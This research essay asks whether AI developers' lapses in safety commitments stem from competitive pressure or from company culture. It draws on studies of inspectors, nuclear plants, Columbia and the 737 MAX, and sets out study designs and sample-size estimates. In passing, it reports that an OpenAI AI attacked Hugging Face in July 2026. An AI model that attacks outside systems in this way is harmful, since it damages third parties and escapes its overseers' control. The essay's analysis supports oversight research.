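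Her explanation depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant. She warns that the result may not hold if safety rules are relaxed, or for a plant that is about to close and has no future profits to protect. She also couldn't measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she had to assume that plants with fewer small failures were also less likely to have a very large one.

The United States may also be an unusually favourable case. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) studied nuclear plants around the world and found that similar reforms had widely varying effects, with the clearest gains in the United States and Canada. It measured how reliably plants ran, not how safe they were, but reliability is relevant because Hausman's explanation depends on owners having a strong reason to keep their plants running.

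### Inspectors who work at more than one site

None of these studies shows whether misconduct comes from particular people or from the places where they work. Suppose one garage passes 96% of cars and another, testing similar cars, passes 88%. The first may have a lax manager or bad habits, or it may have hired lenient inspectors who would behave the same way anywhere. Comparing the two garages can't show which explanation is right, because both the staff and the workplace differ.

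Tracking an inspector who changes garages can separate the workplace's influence from her own habits. For example, an inspector might pass 96% of cars at her first garage, then move to one where the usual rate is 88%. If she still passes 96%, the leniency is her own, whereas a fall to 88% would mean it came from the workplace. If her rate falls to 90%, it has dropped by six of the eight points between the garages, so the workplace accounts for about three-quarters of the difference and her own habits for the rest.

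For *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (2008), Lamar Pierce and Jason Snyder, who later worked on the New York study, followed emissions inspectors who worked at several sites. The inspectors' pass rates shifted toward the norm at each site. Bennett and colleagues take this as evidence that the garage, more than the individual inspector, decides how lenient to be. They add that almost all inspectors earn an hourly wage and that bribes to individuals seem fairly rare, so an inspector gains little directly by passing a car that should fail.

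The main weakness of this method is that inspectors don't move between garages at random. An inspector may leave a garage because she dislikes its standards and look for one that suits her, in which case her conduct might have changed even without the new workplace. Inspectors who work at two garages during the same period provide better evidence, because a change in their own attitudes should affect their work at both.

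A shift toward the local norm also does not prove that culture matters. A garage's norm may come from its manager's values or from competition with nearby garages, and an inspector who becomes more lenient there could be responding to either. Tracking inspectors who change garages can therefore separate the effect of the person from that of the workplace, but separating culture from competition also requires comparing workplaces that face similar competition. The result still counts against one common version of the dispositional explanation, in which replacing a few careless employees would solve the problem.

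### Columbia and the 737 MAX

Statistical studies can show that pressure changes conduct on average, but they rarely show how it affects a particular decision, as accident investigations can. Two of the most thorough investigations concern organizations with strong reputations for engineering.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off its fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

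The board also described strong schedule pressure. NASA had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. Congress and the White House were watching NASA's budget closely, and the shuttle program had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the previous decade. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, so managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. They kept flying after a large piece came off in October 2002, although engineers hadn't yet explained why.

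During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for images that might have shown the damage to the wing, and managers didn't obtain them. The accident investigation board noted that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. A deadline can explain why managers wanted good news, but it doesn't explain as well why they turned down the images. Getting them wouldn't have delayed that flight, though bad news might have delayed later ones.

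NASA put itself under severe schedule pressure even though it had no commercial rival, so an organization can do this without a race. The board also found many of the same failings that investigators had found after the Challenger disaster in 1986. These failings lasted for 17 years under different senior managers, which suggests a stable trait of the organization. But tight budgets and ambitious launch schedules lasted too, so the failings could be explained by either the organization or the pressure on it. Consistency fits both kinds of explanation in Kelley's test as well.

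Boeing was responding to its rival Airbus, which in December 2010 launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with more efficient engines. In July 2011, American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft, but within weeks it committed to putting new engines on the existing 737, which would be much quicker.

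The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. It could act on a reading from a single sensor. False readings contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its findings in September 2020. It blamed pressure to compete with the A320neo, and described how Boeing tried to keep costs down and avoid requiring simulator training for pilots. Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if simulator training proved necessary. The committee also criticized a "culture of concealment", including Boeing's failure to tell pilots that MCAS existed. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the responding employees who did safety work on behalf of the federal regulator reported undue pressure.

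Boeing hurried because of the A320neo, and it wanted to avoid new training because of the promised discount. But Boeing could have used a second sensor and still competed, so the rivalry doesn't fully explain the design. Airbus was competing for the same customers and had no similar disasters, but the comparison is of limited use because Airbus had less need for a risky solution. It had moved first, and the A320 had more room under its wings for larger engines.

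Both investigations also started from a disaster and worked backwards. If nine in ten aircraft programs run under severe schedule pressure and almost none ends in a crash, finding such pressure at Boeing is only weak evidence of why the 737 MAX crashed. The same is true of a secretive culture, if other manufacturers have one. To estimate how much either contributed, investigators would have to examine successful programs just as closely, which they seldom do.

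### How pressure can become culture

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described a process that could connect the two causes. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he pictured an organization as working within three limits. Crossing the first bankrupts it, crossing the second exhausts its staff, and crossing the third makes it unsafe. Managers move away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff move away from exhaustion by finding easier ways to work. Both tend to bring the organization closer to the safety limit.

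People notice high costs and long hours every day, but they usually can't see how close they are to an accident. Backup safeguards can make the danger even harder to see. Suppose a system has four independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten, and an accident happens only when all four fail together, once in 10,000 operations. If one department drops a safeguard to save time, the accident rate rises to one in 1,000, and after 50 operations without an accident the change will look harmless. If two other departments then do the same, the rate rises to one in ten, although each department gave up only one safeguard.

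A shortcut that causes no accident becomes the normal way of working. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the Challenger disaster, called this the normalization of deviance. New employees learn the shortcut as the correct procedure and may keep using it after the deadline that led to it has passed. On this account, pressure creates the shortcut and culture later sustains it, so an observer could blame either one depending on when she looked.

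Rasmussen's model explains how careful people can gradually create a dangerous organization, but it is hard to test. Almost any accident looks like the end of a long drift once investigators know what to look for, and few people examine similar shortcuts at organizations that had no accident. A fair test would measure the safety margin before anything went wrong and check whether it shrank faster under greater pressure.

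Some AI lapses fit the model better than others. The drop in testing time from GPT-4 to o3 is consistent with drift, unless automation really did make up for the lost time. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause fits poorly, because the company did so openly and in a single revision.

### What carries over to AI developers

These studies give good reason to think that pressure can change how organizations behave, even when the people in them stay the same. They don't show that competition always makes companies less safe. Competition led to more lenient testing where customers wanted leniency and the state caught few offenders, but it seems to have made nuclear plants safer because an accident would stop the owner's income.

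Frontier AI has mostly been closer to the first case because, as discussed earlier, market forces do little to prevent catastrophes and developers don't need American regulators' approval to release a model. It moved somewhat toward the second case after the break-ins of July 2026, when incidents became damaging enough that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training.

The sizes of the effects are harder to apply to AI developers. Most were modest. An extra garage nearby changed the result for about one failing car in 80, and a clear improvement in an airline's profits was associated with 7% fewer accidents. These figures give little support to the claim that pressure would make *most* organizations cut corners. But they measure the effect of somewhat more pressure on companies that already faced some. Bennett and colleagues estimated that the first nearby rival had about three times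 the average effect, and that each further rival had a smaller effect than the one before. All the leading AI developers have several close rivals, so competition could have a large effect on all of them even if comparing them showed almost no sign of it.

Effects this small would also be undetectable in the available data. Suppose AI developers fail to keep a safety commitment at 20% of their launches when competitive pressure is low and at 22% when it is high, a relative increase of 10%. A researcher would need about 6,500 launches under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With a few dozen launches, a researcher could expect to detect only a very large effect.

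AI developers also write their own commitments, which may be the most important difference. New York decides what counts as a pass, so a garage under pressure has to break the state's rule or lose the customer, and an airline can't change what counts as a crash. An AI developer under the same pressure can change its rule first, or decide that the rule doesn't cover the new model. Counting violations therefore works much less well for AI developers than for other industries.

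## Which research designs could separate pressure from culture?

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to estimate how much more often a company lapses when pressure rises, and whether some companies respond more strongly than others. They could write the chance that a company fails to keep a particular commitment at a particular launch as

L = b + s × p × c

The baseline, b, is how often the company breaks its commitment under no pressure. Pressure, p, ranges from 0 to 1. Sensitivity, s, is how much the rate of broken commitments rises between no pressure and full pressure. The delay from keeping the commitment, c, is 0 if the launch wouldn't be delayed and 1 if it would be delayed by, say, two months. Under full pressure, a company with a baseline of 10% and a sensitivity of 30 percentage points would break a commitment with c = 1 at 40% of its launches. If c were 0.2,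 the rate would be 16%.

Culture can affect both how often a company lapses without pressure and how much its lapses increase under pressure. At a careless company, staff may forget safety reports even in quiet months, and managers may give way more easily when a rival launches. If lapses rise with pressure by about the same amount at every company, pressure is the more likely cause, unless all the companies share the same weak culture. If the lapse rate rises by 30 percentage points at one company and by five at another under equal pressure, culture probably explains much of the difference.

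Years of pressure can also change a culture. If three years of close competition raised a company's baseline rate of broken commitments from 10% to 20%, researchers who studied only the third year would attribute the extra ten points to the company's culture and miss the role of competition. They would need records from before competition intensified, and would also want to see whether the baseline fell once competition eased.

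### How the more careful company can score worse

Suppose Company A breaks its safety commitments at 10% of its calm launches and 40% of its pressured ones, while Company B breaks them at 20% and 50%. A is more careful in both situations. But if 80% of A's launches are pressured and only 20% of B's are, A's overall rate is 34% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%) and B's is 26% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20%). If half of each company's launches were pressured, A's rate would be 25% and B's would be 35%.

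The existing scorecards don't record pressure, so they could contain reversals like this one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) has a similar limitation. It found that the safety-related words in a model's documentation depended more on who developed the model than on its popularity or technical features. Culture could explain this pattern, but so could differences in the developers' markets, staff or legal risks.

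Researchers can correct for the problem by comparing developers' calm launches separately from their pressured ones, but they may have very few launches of one kind. If B launched 20 models, only four would be pressured. If B's true lapse rate under pressure were 50%, there would be a 31% chance of one lapse or none in those four launches, which would make B look much more careful than it was.

The comparison can also depend on the choice of scale. Measured in percentage points, the two companies are equally sensitive to pressure, which adds 30 points to the lapse rate at each. Measured in odds, which many statistical models use, A is more sensitive, because pressure multiplies its odds of a lapse by six (from 1:9 to 2:3) and B's by only four (from 1:4 to 1:1). Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data. Otherwise, they could pick whichever one supported their view.

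### Measuring pressure without using the lapse

Researchers need measures of competitive pressure that don't depend on whether a lapse followed. One such measure is the capability gap, the difference between a company's best model and its strongest rival's on the day of a launch. They should calculate it from scores available at the time, because managers couldn't have reacted to later corrections. But pressure may not rise steadily with the gap. Players in the race experiment took more risks when they were behind, but a company that is hopelessly behind may have little reason to hurry, and so may one that is far ahead. A study should therefore allow for a lapse rate that peaks between those extremes.

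The number of days since a rival took the lead is easier to measure, provided the researchers fix the list of rival launches in advance. They could use a list compiled for another purpose, such as the one in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which dates 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and 36 by other developers. The paper is about share prices, so nobody chose the dates to match safety lapses. The researchers should also include events that rivals had announced beforehand, such as Google's conference in May 2024. Otherwise they would count GPT-4o as a launch under little competitive pressure.

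Researchers could use market reactions to identify which launches mattered most. From the day of a major developer's release to five trading days later, the shares most exposed to AI gained 1.7 percentage points more than the least exposed shares, compared with 1.0 points for releases by other developers. But a large reaction doesn't always mean more pressure on rival developers, because investors may instead be reconsidering how many chips the industry will need.

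The simplest measure of funding pressure is how many months a company's cash will last. A company with $12 billion that spends $2 billion a month more than it earns has six months left. Private companies rarely publish these figures, so researchers would often have to rely on leaks, though Anthropic will have to report its finances regularly now that its shares trade publicly. A study should also record growth targets because, as Trout notes, a startup can lose its investors' support if its revenue doesn't grow as promised.

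One team should rate the competitive pressure at each launch while another records which safety commitments the developer failed to keep, and neither should see the other's work until both have finished.

### What each design would look for

No published study seems to have applied any of the following designs to AI developers' safety commitments. Several of the designs resemble methods researchers have used to study garages, airlines and other businesses.

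| Design | Data needed | If pressure drives lapses | If culture drives lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a company's own launches | Every launch, the promises due and the pressure at the time | Lapses rise with pressure by a similar amount at every company | Lapses are as common in calm periods, or rise much more at some companies |
| Study a surprise rival launch | Testing and launch plans from before the surprise | Most exposed companies shorten tests or miss deadlines soon afterwards | Little changes, or only some exposed companies lapse |
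| Compare product lines | Launches in each line and the line's exposure to a rival | Lapses rise mainly in the exposed line | Lapses are about equally common in both |
| Compare commitments | Several promises due at one launch and the delay each would cause | Companies mostly break promises that would delay the launch | Companies also break promises that would delay nothing |
| Survey culture early | Staff answers from before the pressure, then later lapses | Scores don't predict who lapses | Companies with low scores lapse more |
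| Run a scenario experiment | Answers from staff at several companies | A rival's move changes answers similarly everywhere | Answers depend mainly on the employer |
| Follow people who change company | Decisions by the same people in both jobs | Their conduct changes with the pressure they face | They adopt the new company's habits even if the pressure is the same |
| Reconstruct decisions | Dated messages, drafts and launch plans | Managers cut safety work after learning of a rival's plans or a funding problem | Managers neglect promises when neither is a concern |

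### Comparing a company's own launches

This comparison excludes lasting differences between companies, as Rose's study of airlines did, but pressured launches may differ from calm ones in other ways. A company may respond to a strong rival by releasing its most capable model, which needs more tests and triggers more commitments than a minor update would. The company would then have more chances to break a commitment, even if the rival did not make it less careful. Researchers should therefore compare flagship models with each other and minor updates with each other.

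Pressure can also change which launches take place. A company under pressure might plan ten launches, postpone four to finish the tests, and break its safety commitments at three of the other six. It would then have broken them at 50% of the launches that went ahead but only 30% of those it had planned. A dataset of launches would also omit GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because it didn't meet the company's standard. A dataset of planned launches would be better, but outsiders seldom know what companies planned.

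### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

A surprise launch by a rival helps with both problems, because the pressure arrives after a company has made its plans. The best-known candidate is DeepSeek R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025 at less than 4% of OpenAI's price for o1-preview. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after early usage figures and outside analyses had circulated. Nvidia's shares fell 17%. AI researchers may have been less surprised than investors, since DeepSeek had described the underlying model in a technical report in December 2024.

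In December, OpenAI said that o3-mini, a small reasoning model, could arrive by the end of January, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*. On 17 January, before DeepSeek released R1, Altman said that the company had finalized a version and would release it in about two weeks. On 28 January, after R1 came out, he wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*. OpenAI released o3-mini three days later. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes the release as a response to R1, which the timing supports but OpenAI's earlier statements don't. OpenAI also maintained that it had kept to its original schedule, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*.

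R1 therefore probably had little effect on how OpenAI tested o3-mini. The o3-mini launch is still a useful check on the method, because a study that found a large effect there would probably be measuring something else. An investigator would need to examine the launches that Altman moved forward, and could identify them only with OpenAI's internal calendar from before 20 January. The investigator could then see whether OpenAI had shortened the tests for those launches or only worked faster on the products.

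Other events can spoil a comparison of the weeks before and after a surprise. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI on the same day that DeepSeek released R1. If developers became less careful that winter, they might have been reacting to weaker federal oversight. Comparing OpenAI with a developer that R1 threatened less could help separate the two explanations, because the change in policy affected both companies.

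The release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI on 16 July 2026 might serve as a second test. The model was close to the best American models in capability, and the market reacted almost at once, which gave American developers a reason to hurry. But five days after the release, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had attacked Hugging Face, which gave them a new reason to be careful. If their lapse rates stayed the same, the two effects might have cancelled out.

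A few days after Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on a widely used index of model performance. Some commentators think American developers hold finished models in reserve to respond to rival releases, though Taboga found no public evidence of this. If they do, a rival's surprise release could bring a launch forward without shortening any tests. Researchers who found no increase in lapses in safety commitments would then learn little about how pressure affects a company that is still testing its model.

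### Products and promises that differ in exposure

Product lines within one company have the same chief executive and usually the same safety policies, but they may face different rivals. Suppose a competitor launches a coding model, and a company's lapse rate then rises from 20% to 45% in its coding line and from 20% to 25% in its video line. The coding line's rate rose by 20 points more than the video line's, and the rival probably accounts for that difference. This assumes that the two rates would have changed by the same amount without the launch.

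But the product lines may not be independent. If managers move safety testers from video to coding, coding lapses fall and video lapses rise, so the rival's effect looks smaller than it is. Products that run on the same underlying model may share one set of safety tests, in which case the researcher has nothing to compare.

Researchers could also compare whole companies that differ in their exposure to competition. After the Kimi K3 release, shares in Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) fell 35.1% and those of MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, fell 17.1%. Alibaba's shares fell only 0.7% and Xiaomi's rose 3.9%, although both companies also develop AI models. Taboga suggests that these larger companies were better protected because they could make money from AI through their other businesses. Researchers could test whether Z.ai and MiniMax became less careful than Alibaba and Xiaomi after the release.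 But Z.ai and MiniMax depend more on AI and have less money to fall back on, so this comparison wouldn't separate the effects of competition from those of funding pressure.

Comparing commitments avoids many of these problems, because a single launch can involve both a promise that would delay it substantially and one that would not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that extra testing can lose a company market share. Assigning a risk tier to a model that has already been tested hardly delays anything. If companies break commitments to avoid delay, they should skip tests much more often than risk tiers, and the difference should grow under competitive pressure.

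Keeping a promise can hurt a company in ways besides delaying a launch. A detailed report may reveal trade secrets or provide evidence for lawsuits, so the company could have a strong reason to withhold it even when publishing it wouldn't delay anything. An investigator would have to ask lawyers and product managers how keeping each promise would hurt the company, preferably before learning which ones it broke.

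Outsiders also find some lapses more easily than others. Anyone can see that a report is missing, but outsiders usually learn of a shortened test only if someone discloses it. Suppose developers shortened ten tests and omitted four reports, but outsiders found only two of the shortened tests and all four omissions. Missing reports would then seem twice as common as shortened tests, and the investigator might blame culture even though most of the lapses were shortened tests, which saved time.

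### Surveys and experiments with staff

In a culture survey, researchers would ask staff what happens when safety work conflicts with a deadline, ideally before a new rival or a shortage of money makes the conflict acute. They might ask whether managers have ever postponed a launch at a tester's request, or whether employees would expect support if they reported a problem. Repeating the survey each year could also show whether culture deteriorates after a long period of pressure.

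Employees may not answer honestly. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff may withhold information from outside reviewers because they benefit from a launch or a higher company valuation, or because they fear breaching a confidentiality agreement. It recommends anonymous surveys, credibly anonymous interviews and clear explanations of what employees may legally say. Even with these safeguards, if people censor themselves most at the companies with the worst cultures, those companies will look better than they are.

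There are also very few companies to compare. If a researcher ranked six developers by survey score and again by later lapses, the correlation between the rankings would have to reach about 0.89 (1 means identical rankings) to be statistically significant by the usual standard. A study this small would probably miss a real but moderate link between culture and lapses.

Laboratory experiments can measure a person's initial tendency and then add a rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is the closest study to this design so far. Its 338 online participants made their first choice before seeing any of their opponent's moves, which gives a rough measure of disposition. Those who started with an unsafe choice tended to choose unsafely later too, though the link was only marginally significant in the most detailed analysis. In that analysis, an unsafe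 move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 for a player who had just chosen safely and was level in the race. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't predict their choices.

Both disposition and pressure therefore seemed to matter, though the evidence for pressure was clearer. But these results came from exploratory analyses, after the researchers' preregistered main hypotheses had failed. The researchers also couldn't measure the effect of introducing competition, because every participant had a rival and only the maximum risk of a setback varied (10%, 60% or 90%). A group that played alone would have made that possible.

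A scenario experiment with AI company staff would be more realistic. Participants would read that a safety test needs two more weeks and that the launch is in three days. A randomly chosen half would also read that a rival released a comparable model the day before, and the other half that no rival launch was likely for months. All would then recommend whether to launch on time. A clear difference between the two groups' answers would show the rival's effect. Comparing that difference across employers would show whether staff at some companies are more sensitive to pressure.

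Researchers can recruit enough people for a scenario experiment. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers to imagine working at a company whose largest model might have conscious experiences, and gave each group a different version of the scenario. Between 168 and 179 researchers answered each version. With groups that large, an experiment would almost always detect a rise from 20% to 45% in the share who recommended launching on time. Comparing employers reliably would require many more people.

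However, *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* explains that stated intentions tend to match behaviour less closely when people face high personal risk or have little control. Both conditions could apply to an employee who opposes a launch. In addition, a few executives usually decide whether to launch, and they are the least likely to take part in a study.

### Job changes and internal documents

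Researchers could follow people who change companies, as Pierce and Snyder did with emissions inspectors. They would need to follow the people who decide how long tests last or when reports appear. Only moves between companies under similar pressure could show the effect of culture.

The method works poorly when few people change jobs. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (2026) explains that researchers can compare two firms only if job changes connect them, directly or through other firms, and that estimates based on a handful of movers are imprecise. Few people have run safety testing at more than one frontier developer, and those who move choose where to go, as the inspectors did. Studying leadership changes within a company has a similar weakness, since boards may replace managers because of earlier lapses.

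Internal documents can show what managers knew when they made a decision. The most useful evidence would be a sequence, such as a plan for six weeks of tests, a message about a rival's launch date, and then a new plan with only two weeks of tests. If managers shortened the tests before they heard about the launch date, competition would be a much weaker explanation.

People at AI companies often discuss their rivals, so a message that mentions one doesn't prove that the rival caused a lapse. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival was the cause. Suppose also that managers would mention the rival in their messages about the decision 40% of the time if it was the cause and 10% of the time if it wasn't. Finding such a message raises the probability to 80%, while finding none lowers it only to 40%. But if managers at that company mention rivals in 35% of decisions that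 rivals didn't influence, finding the message raises the probability only to 53%. The investigator should therefore read the same kinds of documents for launches where the company kept its promises, to learn how often managers mention rivals anyway.

The greatest obstacle is access to company records. Lawsuits produce documents about decisions that went badly, and lawyers on each side choose which documents to emphasize. Outside reviewers with a broad right to inspect records could instead pick launches to study at random, but they would need the company's cooperation or a legal mandate.

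### Promises that change or differ

All these designs need a fixed definition of a lapse, but developers keep revising their promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework.

When developers published accounts of their revisions, they didn't clearly disclose 64% of the material changes, and they didn't mention 30% even in general terms. They were less likely to disclose a weakening than a strengthening. For example, OpenAI had promised to keep enabling external research and government access. The next version of its framework left this to the company's discretion, but OpenAI didn't mention the change in its twelve-item list of revisions.

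A researcher who judged each launch only by the current rules would miss many lapses, and a competitor clause can also hide one. Zhu has published an archive of old versions of the rules, which makes it easier to compare conduct with earlier promises. Researchers should also save their own copies, because developers have replaced nine files without changing the web address or version number.

Zhu's data also show that the same company can behave differently from one revision to the next. Google DeepMind weakened 17 of the 24 existing commitments it changed in version 3.0 of its framework, but only 6 of 16 in version 3.1. A fixed culture wouldn't explain that difference, so researchers could check whether the company was under less pressure the second time. But twelve revisions are too few for a general test. Language models also did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the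 changes independently.

Companies also differ in how much they promise. A developer that breaks three of ten promises has more lapses than one that breaks one of two, but a lower rate. Rates can also mislead, because a company that promises eight weeks of tests and does six has lapsed, while one that promises two weeks and does two has not. Researchers should record what each company did as well as whether it complied.

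Comparing only promises that all the companies made would help, but the same wording can mean different things for different companies. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House commitments included protecting model weights, even for some companies that mostly don't develop models. Other promises are too vague to be broken. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pauses. Researchers should exclude such promises and report how many they excluded, or the companies with the vaguest promises will seem the most reliable.

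### Events that affect every company

The break-ins of July 2026 changed the incentives of several developers at once. If developers broke fewer safety commitments that autumn, researchers who ignored the break-ins might wrongly attribute the drop to new managers or weaker competition. The usual solution is to compare companies within the same month, which cancels out anything that affected them all equally.

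But competition can also affect all developers equally. If a new model from one developer raises the lapse rate by 20 points at each of its rivals, a comparison among those rivals in the same month will show no effect. A within-month comparison can detect the effect of competition only when developers' exposure differs, as when a launch threatens one company's main product but not its rivals'. To measure the pressure they all share, researchers have to compare different periods, but then they can't fully rule out the effects of other events. Using both comparisons would at least show how much the result depends on which one is used.

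### How many launches a study needs

Even a careful study may include too few launches to detect an effect of pressure. Suppose the true lapse rate is 20% at calm launches and 45% at pressured ones, a large difference. With 20 launches of each kind, a standard test would detect it only about 42% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, researchers would need about 51 launches of each kind, or 102 in all. If 80% of the launches were pressured, as might happen at the frontier, they would need about 139 in all.

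Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. If a company lapsed at four of 20 calm launches, it would have to lapse at ten of 20 pressured ones for the difference to be significant. If the true effect were 25 percentage points, the study would then report 30.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses three months as the typical interval between a leading developer's advances on benchmarks. If six companies each had one important launch every three months, they would produce 24 a year, and collecting 102 would take more than four years. Launches that share circumstances also provide less information than independent ones. If launches came in groups of four under the same pressure, with a correlation of 0.2 between lapses within each group, the number required would rise from 102 to about 163.

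Testing whether culture affects companies' sensitivity to pressure takes even more data. Researchers would need roughly 400 launches to detect that pressure raises the lapse rate by 25 percentage points more at one group of companies than at another. They could therefore learn whether pressure increases lapses long before they learned whether some companies resist it better.

Studies would need fewer launches if they recorded how many days late each report was, which gives more information than whether it was late. If reports came ten days later on average under pressure, and delays typically varied by about 15 days, 36 launches of each kind would be enough instead of 51. Researchers could also compare weeks of testing if developers published the start and end dates of their tests.
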